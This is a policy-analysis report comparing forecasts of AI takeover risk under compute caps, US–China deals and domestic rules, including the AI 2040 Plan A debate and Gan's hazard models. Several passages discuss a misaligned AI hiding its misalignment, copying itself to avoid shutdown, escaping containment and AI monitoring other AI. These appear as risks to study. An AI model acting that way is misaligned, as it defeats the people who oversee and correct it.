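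In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from LLMs*, 46 experts gave a median estimate of 0.3% for the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. Their median estimate rose to 1.5% if AI met certain benchmarks, such as matching expert teams on a virology test. A compute cap would prevent that increase only if models below the limit could not meet the benchmarks.

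### The 2023 workshop on hardware policy

The 2023 workshop by Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute seems to be the only one in which a group of forecasters estimated the effects of limits on compute. It lasted two days and had about 20 participants, who were either Metaculus' professional forecasters or specialists in AI or AI policy. The organizers wrote four scenarios for 2030, which differed in how suddenly powerful AI arrived and how well companies and countries cooperated. Participants identified the developments that would lead to each scenario. They then forecast whether those developments would make a policy more likely, and whether a policy would make later dangers less likely.

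One story, "The Pause Perdures", ends with a treaty much like the agreements in this report. After terrorists use AI to blackmail politicians in several countries, the public turns against the technology, and the United States leads an effort to ban training runs above about 10^28 FLOP. China joins because its chip supply depends on doing so. The ban is part of a lasting pause in the story, but it would allow every existing model if it took effect today, because the limit is about ten times the estimated size of the largest run so far. It is also 10,000 times MIRI's limit.

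Participants thought hardware policies were unlikely. They gave a 15% chance to limits on compute by 2027, 15% to mandatory reporting of large training runs by 2026, and 7% to compulsory software on chips that tracks their use by 2028. They gave a 16% chance to the United States and China signing a treaty on mutual transparency about large training runs by 2030. The forecast on reporting was arguably wrong within months, because the American executive order of October 2023 required such reporting, though the requirement did not last.

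The workshop quantified only one effect of compute limits. Limits raised the forecast chance that more than ten developers would be at the frontier in 2030 from 51% to 68%, because the leaders could no longer pull ahead by buying more chips. More developers could mean a fiercer race. The participants who discussed this thought the benefit of slower progress would probably outweigh that harm, but they did not quantify either effect. The workshop also produced a median forecast of four developers at the frontier when transformative AI arrives, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. That is hard to reconcile with the 51%, though the two questions may refer to different years.

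Participants were more hopeful about software rules. They considered a ban on language models calling themselves through their own programming interface. Some feared that such calls would let AI agents improve themselves without human help. Participants put the chance of such self-improvement at 90% without the ban, 67% with it, and 60% if the government also forbade American developers to publish the most powerful models openly. Neither rule would limit compute. Self-improvement is also only a step that might lead to catastrophe, so these figures do not show how much the rules would reduce catastrophic risk.

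The workshop's only forecast of global catastrophe was not conditional on any policy. Participants put the chance that AI would kill more than 10% of the world's population by 2030 at 2%. In 2026, the median LEAP expert put the chance of deaths on the same scale by 2030 at 1%, even under rapid progress. The LEAP forecast covers a shorter period and came from a different, much larger group.

### Baselines that differ by a factor of 160

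*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* describes a project that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023 with 22 people who strongly disagreed about AI risk. Eleven were concerned experts recommended by staff of the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and by members of the effective altruism community. The other eleven were skeptics, nine of them superforecasters. They read, wrote and argued for eight weeks. The median skeptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31.

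The concerned group's median probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 fell from 25% at the start to 20% at the end, while the skeptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Existential catastrophe here means, roughly, extinction or a collapse of civilization, a much worse outcome than the death of 10% of humanity. Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the gap, because each group could summarize the other's arguments well.

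If both groups believed that a cap would halve the risk, the concerned group would expect it to lower the risk by 10 percentage points and the skeptics by 0.06. They may also disagree about whether a cap would halve the risk. The groups disagreed partly about how well society would respond to dangerous AI. Skeptics who already expect governments to step in would see a treaty as one likely form of that response, so they might expect a smaller proportional reduction from a cap.

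The groups were closer on long-run questions. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100. Over the next thousand years, the concerned group saw a 40% chance and the skeptics a 30% chance that AI would lead to extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median skeptic expected this in 2450. A 20-year cap would cover most of the period that the concerned group considers dangerous, but hardly any of the period that the skeptics do.

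Participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers by 2030 would change their minds about the risk by 2100. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. They expected even a top crux to close only about 5% of the gap between their forecasts, or roughly one percentage point out of 20.

McCaslin and colleagues used conditional trees, which are diagrams of events and the forecasts that follow from them, to measure how informative different events would be about AI risk. They turned their interviews into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters estimated how likely the events were and how each answer would change their probability of human extinction from AI. The team then calculated each question's value of information, which is high when an event is reasonably likely and would change the forecaster's mind. A score of 100%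 would mean that the answer was as informative as learning whether AI causes extinction. The highest-scoring question, about AI causing large-scale deaths and governments responding ineffectually, scored 6.34%. A question about compute restrictions, taken from an existing forecasting site for comparison, scored 0.13%.

These superforecasters may still have thought compute restrictions would be useful. A question scores low if the event seems very improbable, however much it would matter, or if two effects cancel out. For example, restrictions may reduce the risk while their adoption signals that the world has become more dangerous. In the earlier example with signing rates of 30% and 10%, news of the signing would slightly raise a forecaster's estimate of the risk, from 11.5% to 12.6%, rather than lower it.

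### How accurate the forecasters have been

Nobody can yet score a forecast about 2100, but similar forecasters have answered questions with earlier deadlines. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* examines a 2022 tournament with 169 participants. On the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate overall. Their record therefore gives no strong reason to trust one group's baseline over the other's.

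Both groups have tended to underestimate AI progress. They did so on several older tests of mathematics and language, and it happened again in LEAP's fourth survey, in late 2025. The median expert predicted that the best AI system would solve 14% of the problems on a hard programming benchmark in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader of the institute's post objected that this meant only 5 problems out of 15, two more than the best earlier models had solved between them, but the score still came about five years sooner than the median expert predicted.

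If experts underestimate progress, they probably also underestimate the chance of the rapid scenario, and therefore both the overall risk and how much a cap could reduce that risk. LEAP's conditional forecasts avoid part of this error because the forecasters don't have to guess the pace. They still have to judge how dangerous AI would be at a given pace, and the experts have almost no track record on this. The first evidence may come from smaller harms. In the ninth survey, the median expert predicted that cybercrime losses reported to the FBI, which were nearly $21 billion in 2025, would reach $46 billion in 2031 under slow progress and $70 billion under rapid progress. One of those forecasts may be testable within five years, unless progress is moderate.

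## Individual researchers' risk estimates with and without an agreement

None of those panels forecast the risk of catastrophe under a treaty, but a few individual researchers have. The most detailed estimates come from a small group who worked together on a scenario called *AI 2040*. The group compares broad plans, in which a deal between the United States and China comes with far more safety research, so its estimates do not isolate the effect of a compute cap.

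### Greenblatt's five plans

Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. His question was how much danger remains at different levels of political will to deal with misaligned AI. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, describes five levels:

- Under Plan A, countries cooperate closely, slow AI development and give safety researchers about ten years.
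- Under Plan B, the US government secures a lead of one to three years and devotes it to safety.
- Under Plan C, the leading AI company spends its own lead of two to nine months on safety, then hands further work over to AI systems that it hopes are trustworthy.
- Under Plan D, a small team inside a company does what it can with little compute and little support.
- Under Plan E, almost nobody makes an effort.

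Greenblatt puts the risk of AI takeover at 75% under Plan E and 7% under Plan A, a fall of 68 percentage points, or about 91% in relative terms.

The 68-point difference between Plans E and A should not be credited entirely to international agreement, because safety work also grows from almost nothing in E to a decade of heavy investment in A. Plans B, C and D all include some safety work that needs no foreign government's consent. Comparing E and A alone doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the agreement and how much from the safety work.

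Political will causes a further problem, because it leads governments both to sign agreements and to take safety seriously afterwards. Competence played the same role in the earlier example of governments that manage AI well with or without a treaty. Greenblatt's 7% would not apply to two governments that signed a cap reluctantly, because they would have the agreement without the will. He concludes that safety advocates should concentrate on Plans C and D, given how likely each plan is and how much risk it carries.

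### The deal in AI 2040

The AI Futures Project is a nonprofit best known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which a race between the United States and China ends badly. The sequel, *AI 2040*, appeared in July 2026, with Greenblatt as one of six authors. *AI 2040* presents its Plan A as a recommendation rather than a prediction.

Hamamoto (2026) summarizes the story in *What Is AI 2040?*. In 2029, the United States proposes a deal and China accepts. Owners of large data centers declare their chips, each country sends inspectors to the other, and both pause new training runs while existing models stay in use. Research resumes in 2030, almost entirely in public. In 2035, AI equals the best human experts in every field, and the parties stop making it more capable and spend the next five years on alignment. In 2040, regulators let development toward superintelligence resume, about ten years later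 than without the deal.

Plan A restrains AI capability, and above all progress in algorithms, so it is not a compute cap in the usual sense. After an initial pause, it lets the world's stock of chips grow to the equivalent of 60 billion H100s by 2034. It favors improving AI through more compute because people can't recall a leaked algorithm the way they can switch off a data center.

Their Plan S is closer to MIRI's draft treaty. It halts frontier development indefinitely, has inspectors check that most chips are not running large training jobs, and bans research into better algorithms. They think it might be better than Plan A, but they expect such a deal to collapse within a decade or so, with less alignment research completed by then. They give no risk figure for Plan S in their comparison of the plans.

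The case for Plan A depends on what researchers could do with ten years. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, the AI Futures Project's executive director, argues that a few months would probably not be enough. A misaligned AI might recognize that it is misaligned and hide this until it no longer needs to, so ordinary testing would miss the failures that matter most. Developers may also have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence and restart training with a different design. Kokotajlo doubts that humans could solve alignment without AI help, even in a decade. But he finds it plausible that a billion trustworthy AIs, working as researchers and thinking at 100 times human speed, could do it in a few years.

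In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, who contributed to the scenario, explains that the plan does not assume the AIs doing research are trustworthy at the start. Guarded data centers would keep them from escaping, and AIs from other companies and countries would watch everything they did. Alexander thinks this could work for AI at the level of top human experts but not for superintelligence, which is why the plan places the 2035 pause before superintelligence. If AI systems become hard to contain before they become useful for alignment research, the pause is worth much less.

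### The authors' estimates for each plan

Eli Lifland, another of the authors, estimated how each plan would turn out if the United States attempted it starting in early 2029. Hamamoto reports Lifland's figures as chances of avoiding a misaligned takeover, and the table below converts them to risks of one. The last column gives the range of probabilities that five of the authors assign to each plan happening.

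| Plan | Time from automated coding to AI capable of takeover | Risk of misaligned takeover | Chance of a great future | Chance that it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified US–China deal | about 6 years | 28% | 42% | 3–15% |
| B: sabotage of China's program | 2–3 years | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C+: domestic regulation | about 1.5 years | 55% | 25% | 8–25% |
| C: leading company slows down | about 1.1 years | 60% | 20% | 10–20% |
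| D: race | about 1 year | 75% | 10% | 25–50% |

Going from a race to domestic regulation lowers the estimated risk by 20 percentage points, and replacing domestic regulation with a verified deal lowers it by another 27. By this estimate, the deal accounts for a little over half of the total 47-point fall.

But the plans with more international cooperation also include more safety work. Plan D gives safety research 500,000 H100-years of compute (an H100-year is one H100 chip running for a year) and 200 researcher-years. Plan A gives it 100 billion H100-years and a million researcher-years. Much of that increase comes from the deal, since it would be hard to fit a million researcher-years into a one-year race. Some of it comes from a separate decision to spend money on safety, and Plan A also makes companies publish their research. If governments agreed to slow down without funding safety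 or requiring publication, the deal would presumably reduce the risk by less than 27 points. Lifland's comparison doesn't include such a plan.

How much the deal lowers the risk also depends on what would happen without it. The authors consider Plan D the most likely single outcome, but they also give substantial probabilities to Plans B, C+ and C. Weighting Lifland's risk estimates for these four plans by the midpoints of the ranges in the last column gives a baseline risk of about 65%. The deal lowers that baseline by about 37 points, rather than 47. This baseline is crude because it combines one author's risk estimates with five authors' probabilities.

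Lifland's figures are medians across better and worse versions of each plan, so they may not reflect a serious chance of failure. Suppose two-thirds of attempted deals hold and leave a 15% risk, while the other third collapse and leave an 80% risk. The median risk is then 15%, but the average is about 37%. A government deciding whether to attempt a deal needs the average.

The "great future" column shows how much the estimates depend on the outcome chosen. Under Plan A, humanity has an estimated 72% chance of avoiding a misaligned takeover but only a 42% chance of a great future. The 30-point gap includes cases where humans keep control of AI but things still go badly, for instance because a few people use it to seize power. Similarly, the 50% for Plan B covers AI takeover but not the war that sabotage might start.

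Lifland says he is not at all confident in the exact numbers, only in the conclusion that Plan A is much better than Plans B to D. He and his colleagues give similar estimates of takeover risk under Plan A, from 19% to 30%, but they disagree widely about the race in Plan D, where Kokotajlo estimates 90% and Greenblatt 45%. Kokotajlo therefore expects Plan A to reduce the risk by at least 60 percentage points and Greenblatt expects at most 26, a gap that comes almost entirely from their different estimates under Plan D.

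Greenblatt may think that much of the benefit is available without a treaty. He put the risk of takeover at about 20% in the scenario's version of Plan C, in which the leading American company pauses for a few months, while Kokotajlo and the lead author, Thomas Larsen, put it at about 70%. Greenblatt's 20% is at the low end of the authors' range for Plan A. But his 2025 estimate for a strong international agreement was 7%, far below that range. His two estimates are for slightly different questions, and he may have changed his mind in between.

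Kokotajlo's estimates also vary with the question. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* reports that he puts the chance of total catastrophe under Plan A at roughly 15%, below the 19 to 30% range for misaligned takeover. He thinks loss of control is more likely than not under current race conditions. He also doubts that Plan A will happen, and overall does not expect researchers to solve alignment in time.

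### A domestic rule that lowers the risk from 75% to 40%

*AI 2040* puts international coordination before serious domestic regulation. By August 2026, its authors thought the reverse order might work better. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes rules that the United States could adopt alone and gives two risk figures for one of them.

Under this rule, independent assessors get the same access to an AI company as its employees. They estimate how much existential risk the company's work will create over a coming period, and the government bars the company from exceeding a set level. In the worked example, full-speed AI development takes 1.5 years to get from fully automated coding to AI that dominates top human experts, with a 75% chance of irreversible AI takeover. The rule lowers that chance to around 40%, or roughly 1% a month for each of three leading companies,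 while keeping the United States ahead of China.

Because this rule is domestic, the 35-point fall doesn't measure what a US–China agreement would add. The figures are only "for the sake of example" and come with a warning of high uncertainty about both the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of alignment. They are somewhat more optimistic than Lifland's 55% for domestic regulation, perhaps because the example assumes competent assessors whom the companies cannot pressure into low estimates.

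The proposal still favors an agreement over the United States acting alone. It estimates that American companies are four to eight months ahead of Chinese ones, and that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because Chinese companies learn so much from American models and methods. Acting alone could therefore gain about a year, while an agreement could gain several years and possibly decades.

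If the United States adopted such a rule anyway, the baseline for a later treaty would be 40% in this example, not 75%. Only reductions below 40% would count as the treaty's effect.

The paper also compares the risk limit with required shares of compute, such as a rule that companies spend at least 70% on outside customers and 25% on published safety research. It argues that fixed shares would slow progress mostly while AI is still fairly weak, but extra time is most valuable later, when AI is more dangerous and more useful for alignment research. A fixed cap on training runs may have the same weakness. Two caps that each delay superintelligence by five years could reduce the risk by different amounts, depending on what AI can do during those years.

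Irreversible takeover is hard to define. Some proposed signs come late, such as the deaths of more than a billion people, and others come early, such as a chief executive no longer being able to turn off the company's data center. The late signs are clearer, but by then governments may have lost the power to respond. Two forecasters who both use the word "takeover" may mean different points in that sequence.

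### Objections to Plan A

The most detailed criticism concerns the compute that would accumulate during the slowdown. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* calculates that the world's compute would grow about 100-fold from 2030 to 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The scenario's own estimate is that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly builds better AI, about five times faster. If the deal collapsed in 2033, an explosion would therefore be 25 times as fast and might take two weeks instead of a year. If the deal collapsed in 2040, an explosion would be about 600 times as fast and might take a day.

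How much this matters depends on the baseline risk. As Forethought points out, if extinction is already 99% likely, a faster explosion can hardly make it more likely. But if the risk is only 10% because a shortage of compute would have prevented an explosion, building all that compute and then losing the agreement could raise the risk dramatically.

To illustrate the difference with invented numbers, suppose a deal halves the risk of catastrophe if it holds. A pessimist puts the risk at 80% without a deal and 90% if a deal collapses. The deal then lowers the overall risk unless its chance of collapse exceeds 80%. A more optimistic forecaster puts the risk at 10% without a deal and 40% after a collapse, so the deal raises the overall risk once its chance of collapse passes about 14%.

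Plan A anticipates this objection and proposes "mutually assured compute destruction". The United States would build its new data centers in Mongolia, and China would build its in Canada, where the rival could destroy them if the deal broke down. Chips would also stop working without regular permission from the other side. Forethought doubts that this would work. Detecting a violation might take days, and by then the intelligence explosion could be over. The country that responded would also lose its own data centers, and probably factories and robots, since a violator could otherwise rebuild quickly. Its leaders might prefer to join the race.

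Forethought leans toward an alternative much closer to a compute cap, in which governments ban new chip factories and data centers and let AI improve slowly through software. If the agreement collapsed, there would be no large stock of chips to speed up the race. The disadvantages are that software leaks to covert projects more easily than hardware, and that AI built with little compute may reason in ways humans cannot read. Forethought is unsure which approach is safer but thinks governments should start with the hardware limit, because adding chips later is easier than destroying them. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement proposed a similar "Plan A*" and guessed that heavy limits on the supply of compute could gain 15 to 30 years in many possible futures. Neither Forethought nor the commenter estimated the risk of catastrophe under the alternative.

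Some critics think that limits on data centers miss the main danger. One of them, another commenter on the same announcement, expects researchers to discover and publish an algorithm so efficient that superhuman AI could run on modest hardware. The commenter puts the chance of extinction or lost human control at 98% if the large AI companies continue roughly as they have, and the chance of extinction within three years at 95% even if only the US and Chinese governments had the algorithm. The commenter's remedy is to stop researchers from sharing discoveries at all. The Plan A team replied that such a ban would have some benefits but would make it harder for the public to judge AI risks and safety cases. The team also says that Plan A would slow algorithmic progress considerably.

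*Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, by the blogger thezvi, collects many other responses. Nate Soares of MIRI doubts that Plan A would work as written, because people who use AI to study alignment would probably settle on wrong answers and press ahead. He thinks its main value is the chance that it would produce evidence alarming enough to make governments switch to a shutdown. Richard Ngo, who helped critique drafts of the scenario, complains that readers can't easily tell which parts are goals and which are forecasts. That is a fair objection to the story, in which American leaders make only good decisions, but it applies less to Lifland's estimates, which also cover bad versions of the plan.

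Other critics reject the scenario itself. The journalist Timothy B. Lee finds it implausible because he does not believe that superintelligence would be close to all-powerful. thezvi replies that superintelligence is probably coming soon, but accepts that people who disagree should oppose Plan A, since it would impose high costs to prevent something they don't expect. None of these skeptics estimates the risk both with and without an agreement. The median skeptic in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project put the probability of existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.12%. Lifland's estimates imply that a deal would cut the risk by about 63% relative to a race. The same proportional cut would lower the median skeptic's figure by less than 0.08 percentage points.

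Other risks could easily cancel out a benefit that small. Astral Codex Ten notes that advanced AI might help prevent nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other dangers, and that the total risk from them grows the longer AI is delayed. By the median skeptic's estimate, a ten-year delay would do more harm than good if it increased those other risks by a hundredth of a percentage point per year. Alexander thinks the two kinds of risk would balance only after decades, but he starts from a much higher estimate of the danger from AI.

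### The paired estimates side by side

The table lists the estimates that have a figure for both conditions. The ratio is the risk under the second condition divided by the risk under the first, so a smaller ratio means a larger relative reduction. For Kokotajlo's and Greenblatt's 2026 estimates, the risk under Plan A is the range of the authors' estimates.

| Who | Conditions compared | Outcome | Horizon | Risk under first condition | Risk under second condition | Fall in points | Ratio |
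|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, 2025 | Almost no safety effort; strong international cooperation with ten years of safety work | AI takeover | None given | 75% | 7% | 68 | 0.09 |
| Lifland, in Hamamoto | Race; verified US–China deal | Misaligned takeover | From 2029, no end date | 75% | 28% | 47 | 0.37 |
| Lifland, in Hamamoto | US regulation; verified US–China deal | Misaligned takeover | From 2029, no end date | 55% | 28% | 27 | 0.51 |
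| Kokotajlo, in Hamamoto | Race; verified US–China deal | Misaligned takeover | From 2029, no end date | 90% | 19–30% | 60–71 | 0.21–0.33 |
| Greenblatt, 2026, in Hamamoto | Race; verified US–China deal | Misaligned takeover | From 2029, no end date | 45% | 19–30% | 15–26 | 0.42–0.67 |
| AI Futures Project | Full speed; US limit on risk, no treaty | Irreversible AI takeover | The takeoff period, 1.5 years at full speed | 75% | about 40% | 35 | 0.53 |

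The average fall across the six rows, about 44 percentage points, is meaningless because the rows are not comparable. It combines a treaty with a domestic rule, and a race in which companies do a little safety work with one in which they do almost none. It also counts Lifland and Greenblatt twice each and includes one row that was meant as an illustration rather than a forecast. Averaging the ratios would have the same problems.

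The three baselines of 75% also do not confirm one another. Greenblatt's is for a world with almost no safety effort, and his 2026 estimate for an ordinary race was 45%. The other two come from the same organization. All six rows come from people who worked on *AI 2040* or from the nonprofit that published it. These forecasters share many assumptions about how quickly AI would improve itself and how much extra time would help, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent forecasters would be.

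No row fits a treaty that caps training runs at 10^24 FLOP. The four rows with a verified US–China deal all assume that compute keeps growing, and the estimates exclude the indefinite halt, the plan that most resembles such a cap.

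## Models that add up risk over time

Lifland and his colleagues gave a risk for each plan, but their figures don't show how extra months lower risk. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) gives equations for this relationship. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models one leading AI lab through the takeoff period, the time from AI that automates software engineering to AI that dominates top human experts. Two companion papers apply the same equations to other questions.

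None of the three papers models a compute cap. They cover pauses, limits on monthly risk and rules for dividing a lab's compute, and in all of them the total stock of compute keeps growing. Their equations can still help in judging a cap, because it is easy to set that growth to zero and see how the risk changes.

### From compute to hazard

The lab's stock of compute, K, grows at a constant rate G:

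K(t) = K₀ × e^(Gt)

Gan sets G so that the lab's stock of compute doubles every six months, making it eight times as large after 18 months. At full speed, meaning without regulation, the lab uses 50% of this compute for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers.

Capability, F, runs from 0 at the start of the takeoff period to 1 at the end. It rises at this pace:

pace = φ(F) × √(xK)

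Here x is the share of compute used for capability research, so xK is the amount of compute used for it. Because of the square root, four times as much research compute only doubles the pace. The factor φ(F) represents the speedup from AI systems helping to build their successors, and it grows tenfold over the takeoff period. Growth in compute and in φ(F) together makes progress 28 times as fast at the end as at the start. At full speed, the lab gets halfway in 15 months and finishes in three more.

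Meanwhile, safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, S, which Gan measures by the protection it gives. Raising S by 0.69 halves the danger from any given system. When safety research gets its usual 5% of compute, S grows by 0.086 a month, so each month of research reduces all later danger by 8.3%. Extra compute has diminishing returns, so even a lab that put all its compute into safety research would learn only 2.74 times as fast.

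The catastrophe in the model is an irreversible loss of human control over AI. Its hazard, the chance per month that it happens given that it hasn't happened yet, is

hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × pace] × e^(−S)

h(F) is the state hazard, the danger of having a system of that capability in use. A system that runs for twice as many months has twice as many chances to act against its developers' intentions. k(F) is the step hazard, the danger of building a stronger system whose properties nobody yet knows. It depends on how far capability advances, however long that takes. A halt in development removes the step hazard while it lasts, but the state hazard continues because the existing system stays in use. The factor e^(−S) reduces both hazards as safety knowledge grows.

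Adding up the hazard over the whole takeoff period gives the accumulated hazard, H, and the probability of catastrophe is

P = 1 − e^(−H)

The formula uses an exponential because a catastrophe of this kind can happen only once. A hazard of 1% a month for a year adds up to H = 0.12, but the probability of catastrophe is about 11%, because each month's hazard applies only if the catastrophe hasn't already happened.

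At full speed, the hazard rises from 0.0047 a month to 1.20. It can exceed 1 because it is a rate. If it stayed at 1.20 for a month, the chance of catastrophe in that month would be about 70%. Three quarters of the accumulated hazard falls in the last three months, when capability rises fastest.

### What a year of safety research buys

Gan starts from the AI Futures Project's example, in which full-speed development carries a 75% risk. That risk corresponds to an accumulated hazard of H = −ln(0.25) = 1.386. A year of safety research at the usual share adds 12 × 0.086 = 1.03 to S, which multiplies all later hazard by e^(−1.03), or 0.36.

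Suppose the lab pauses development for a year at the start of the takeoff period, continues its safety research, and then resumes development as originally planned. If we ignore the hazard during that year, H falls to 1.386 × 0.36 = 0.50 and the risk falls from 75% to 39%. If safety research were half as productive, the multiplier would be 0.60 and the risk 56%. If it were useless, the risk would stay at 75%. The table repeats the calculation for lower baselines.

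| Baseline risk | After a year, research as productive as in Gan's fit | Half as productive | Useless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 39% | 56% | 75% |
| 25% | 10% | 16% | 25% |
| 5% | 1.8% | 3.0% | 5% |

The year of research removes 64% of the later hazard in every row, but the risk falls by about half from a 75% baseline and by nearly two-thirds from a 5% baseline. From a 99% baseline it would fall only to 81%, because the remaining hazard is usually still enough to cause a catastrophe. Two forecasters who agree on how much safety research reduces the hazard can therefore report different relative reductions in risk if their baselines differ.

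The 39% follows from how Gan fitted the model. Gan set the productivity of safety research at 0.086 a month so that a year's halt would leave a 40% risk, and the hazard during the halt accounts for the one-point difference. The 40% comes from the AI Futures Project, which gave it for a US rule limiting each company's risk. Gan assumed that the rule was equivalent to a year's halt. If the AI Futures Project had used 56% in its example, the fitted productivity would have been about half as high. Nobody has measured how much hazard a month of safety research removes.

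The table keeps the baseline at 75% even when research is half as productive. But a lab at full speed does safety research too, and if that research is less productive while the systems are just as dangerous, the baseline rises to 93.5% in Gan's calculation. A year's halt would then lower the risk to about 80%. Keeping the baseline fixed suits a forecaster who is confident about it, while letting it change with the research suits one who is confident about how dangerous unprotected systems are but unsure about the research.

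### When delay fails or does harm

If safety research produces nothing, slowing development increases the risk. Gan splits the full-speed hazard of 1.386 evenly between state and step hazard. If development takes twice as long at every level of capability, the state hazard doubles from 0.693 to 1.386, while the step hazard stays at 0.693. The total hazard is then 2.079, and the risk rises from 75% to 87.5%.

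The effect of a real rule would depend on how productive safety research is. One of Gan's rules limits capability research to 7.7% of compute and raises safety research to 25%, which lengthens the takeoff period from 18 months to 30. This rule lowers the risk by 59 percentage points at the fitted productivity of safety research, but raises it by 5 points if that research is useless.

A halt can also come too late. Halting for one more month reduces accumulated hazard by roughly the knowledge gained that month times the hazard still ahead, minus the hazard of waiting. At the start of the takeoff period, the reduction is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117. Later, the system in use is more dangerous and less hazard remains for new knowledge to reduce, so with the usual safety research the value of halting turns negative just before month 16. By the end of the period, the state hazard is about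 0.6 a month, and a year's halt then would add about 4.5 to the accumulated hazard, making catastrophe nearly certain.

The risk that remains after a halt depends heavily on how the lab uses its compute during the halt. Gan compares two one-year pauses, each at its best starting date. The remaining risk is about 20% if the lab moves its capability-research compute into safety research. It is about 63% if the lab uses all its compute to serve customers, because the only learning that continues is the kind that needs no dedicated compute. A treaty that halts frontier training without rules for how the freed chips are used could have either result.

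### A growing stock and a frozen stock

Companies can keep buying chips under a pause on capability, but not under a cap on the stock of compute. The table shows the results of Gan's equations for both policies, with the halt at the start of the takeoff period and safety research at its usual 5% share throughout. Gan reports the 40% and 70% figures. The other figures for halts and frozen stocks come from using the relevant growth path for compute in the same equations and parameters.

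| Policy | Months of development | Risk, research at fitted productivity | Risk, useless research |
|---|---|---|---|
| No halt, stock grows | 18 | 75% | 75% |
| One-year halt, stock grows throughout | 11 | 52% | 70% |
| One-year halt, stock frozen during the halt only | 18 | 40% | 76% |
| No halt, stock frozen throughout | 32 | 63% | 91% |
| One-year halt, stock frozen throughout | 32 | 31% | 91% |

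If the stock of compute keeps growing during a year-long halt, a lab restarts with four times the compute and finishes in 11 months instead of 18. If safety research works, the risk after the halt is 52% instead of 40%, because the lab has less time to learn while it develops. If safety research is useless, the faster restart helps a little because the lab spends fewer months with dangerous systems, and the risk falls to 70%, which is lower than with no halt.

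Freezing the compute stock throughout relies more on safety research than a pause does. It gives the best result in the table if the research works and the worst if it doesn't. Without a halt, if the research is only half as productive as in the fit, the risk is about 79%, compared with a baseline of 75%. Development continues under the freeze, but the takeoff period lengthens to 32 months, and all of the remaining acceleration comes from better AI researchers.

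These rows may make the frozen stock look better than it is, because safety research in the main scenario depends on its share of compute and not on the amount. If good safety research needs very large experiments, a frozen stock would slow it down too. In a version of the model where safety research scales with compute, the pause that moves research compute into safety lowers the risk by 68 points instead of 55, and some of that gain would disappear under a cap.

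Forethought's dry-tinder objection to Plan A was that compute built up under an agreement would make a later collapse much more dangerous. The equations seem to contradict this in the useless-research column, but only because Gan assumes that the monthly step hazard is proportional to the pace. Passing through a range of capabilities twice as fast then halves the total risk from the state hazard and leaves the total from the step hazard unchanged. If each total starts at 1, their sum falls from 2 to 1.5. If the monthly step hazard instead grew with the square of the pace, the step total would double and the sum would rise to 2.5. Growth that steep seems quite possible, since at a faster pace people have less time to test each system or notice a warning.

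Gan also assumes that research speed grows with the square root of compute, so ten times the compute makes research about 3.2 times as fast. Forethought used a fivefold speedup for the same increase. Compute grows only fourfold during a one-year halt in Gan's analysis, far less than in Forethought's example.

Under an agreement, a growing stock also gives a covert project more to work with. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) calculates that a country six months behind a paused leader would need 12 months to catch up if it began cheating at the start of the pause, but only 5.7 months if it waited two years.

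MIRI and ControlAI propose a cap on the compute used in any single training run, but these equations have no term for such a limit. They include the total compute used in capability research, which a lab could keep the same by splitting it into smaller runs. To model the cap, a forecaster would have to judge how much it would slow AI progress.

### A risk of 8% instead of 75%

The lowest risk that Gan highlights comes from a ceiling on monthly hazard, the kind of domestic rule that the AI Futures Project proposed. The regulator promises that the hazard will never exceed 0.0492 a month, about 1.6% for each of three leading companies, and that no level of capability will arrive more than 12 months late. The 12 months represent the time a rival country would need to catch up.

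The lab keeps both promises by putting all its compute into safety research for the first year. By then its stock of compute has quadrupled, so it can follow the original full-speed path a year late with 12.5% of its compute in capability research instead of 50%. The other 87.5% goes to safety research. The risk of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed.

The drawback is that customers get no service until the takeoff period ends in month 30, so they lose everything they would have received in the first two years. Over five years, the loss is only 13% of the value of the services, because most of that value comes after the takeoff period, when the systems are far better and compute is more plentiful.

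The result holds only if safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as in the fit. Gan also shows that no rule can keep both promises if productivity is below 0.57 times the fitted value. Without any safety knowledge, the final system's state hazard would be 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling, so bringing it down to the ceiling takes 5.8 halvings. At the fitted productivity, with every chip in safety research, one halving takes 2.9 months, so the lab needs at least 17.2 months. It has 30, made up of 18 months of full-speed development and the year of permitted delay. Productivity can therefore fall to 17.2/30, or 0.57, of the fitted value before the lab runs out of time. Whether any rule can keep both promises between 0.57 and 0.69 is an open question.

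The 8% and 75% figures assume different productivities. The 8% is the risk under the plan at a productivity of 0.69, the lowest at which the plan works. The 75% is the full-speed risk at the fitted productivity, where the risk under the plan is 2%.

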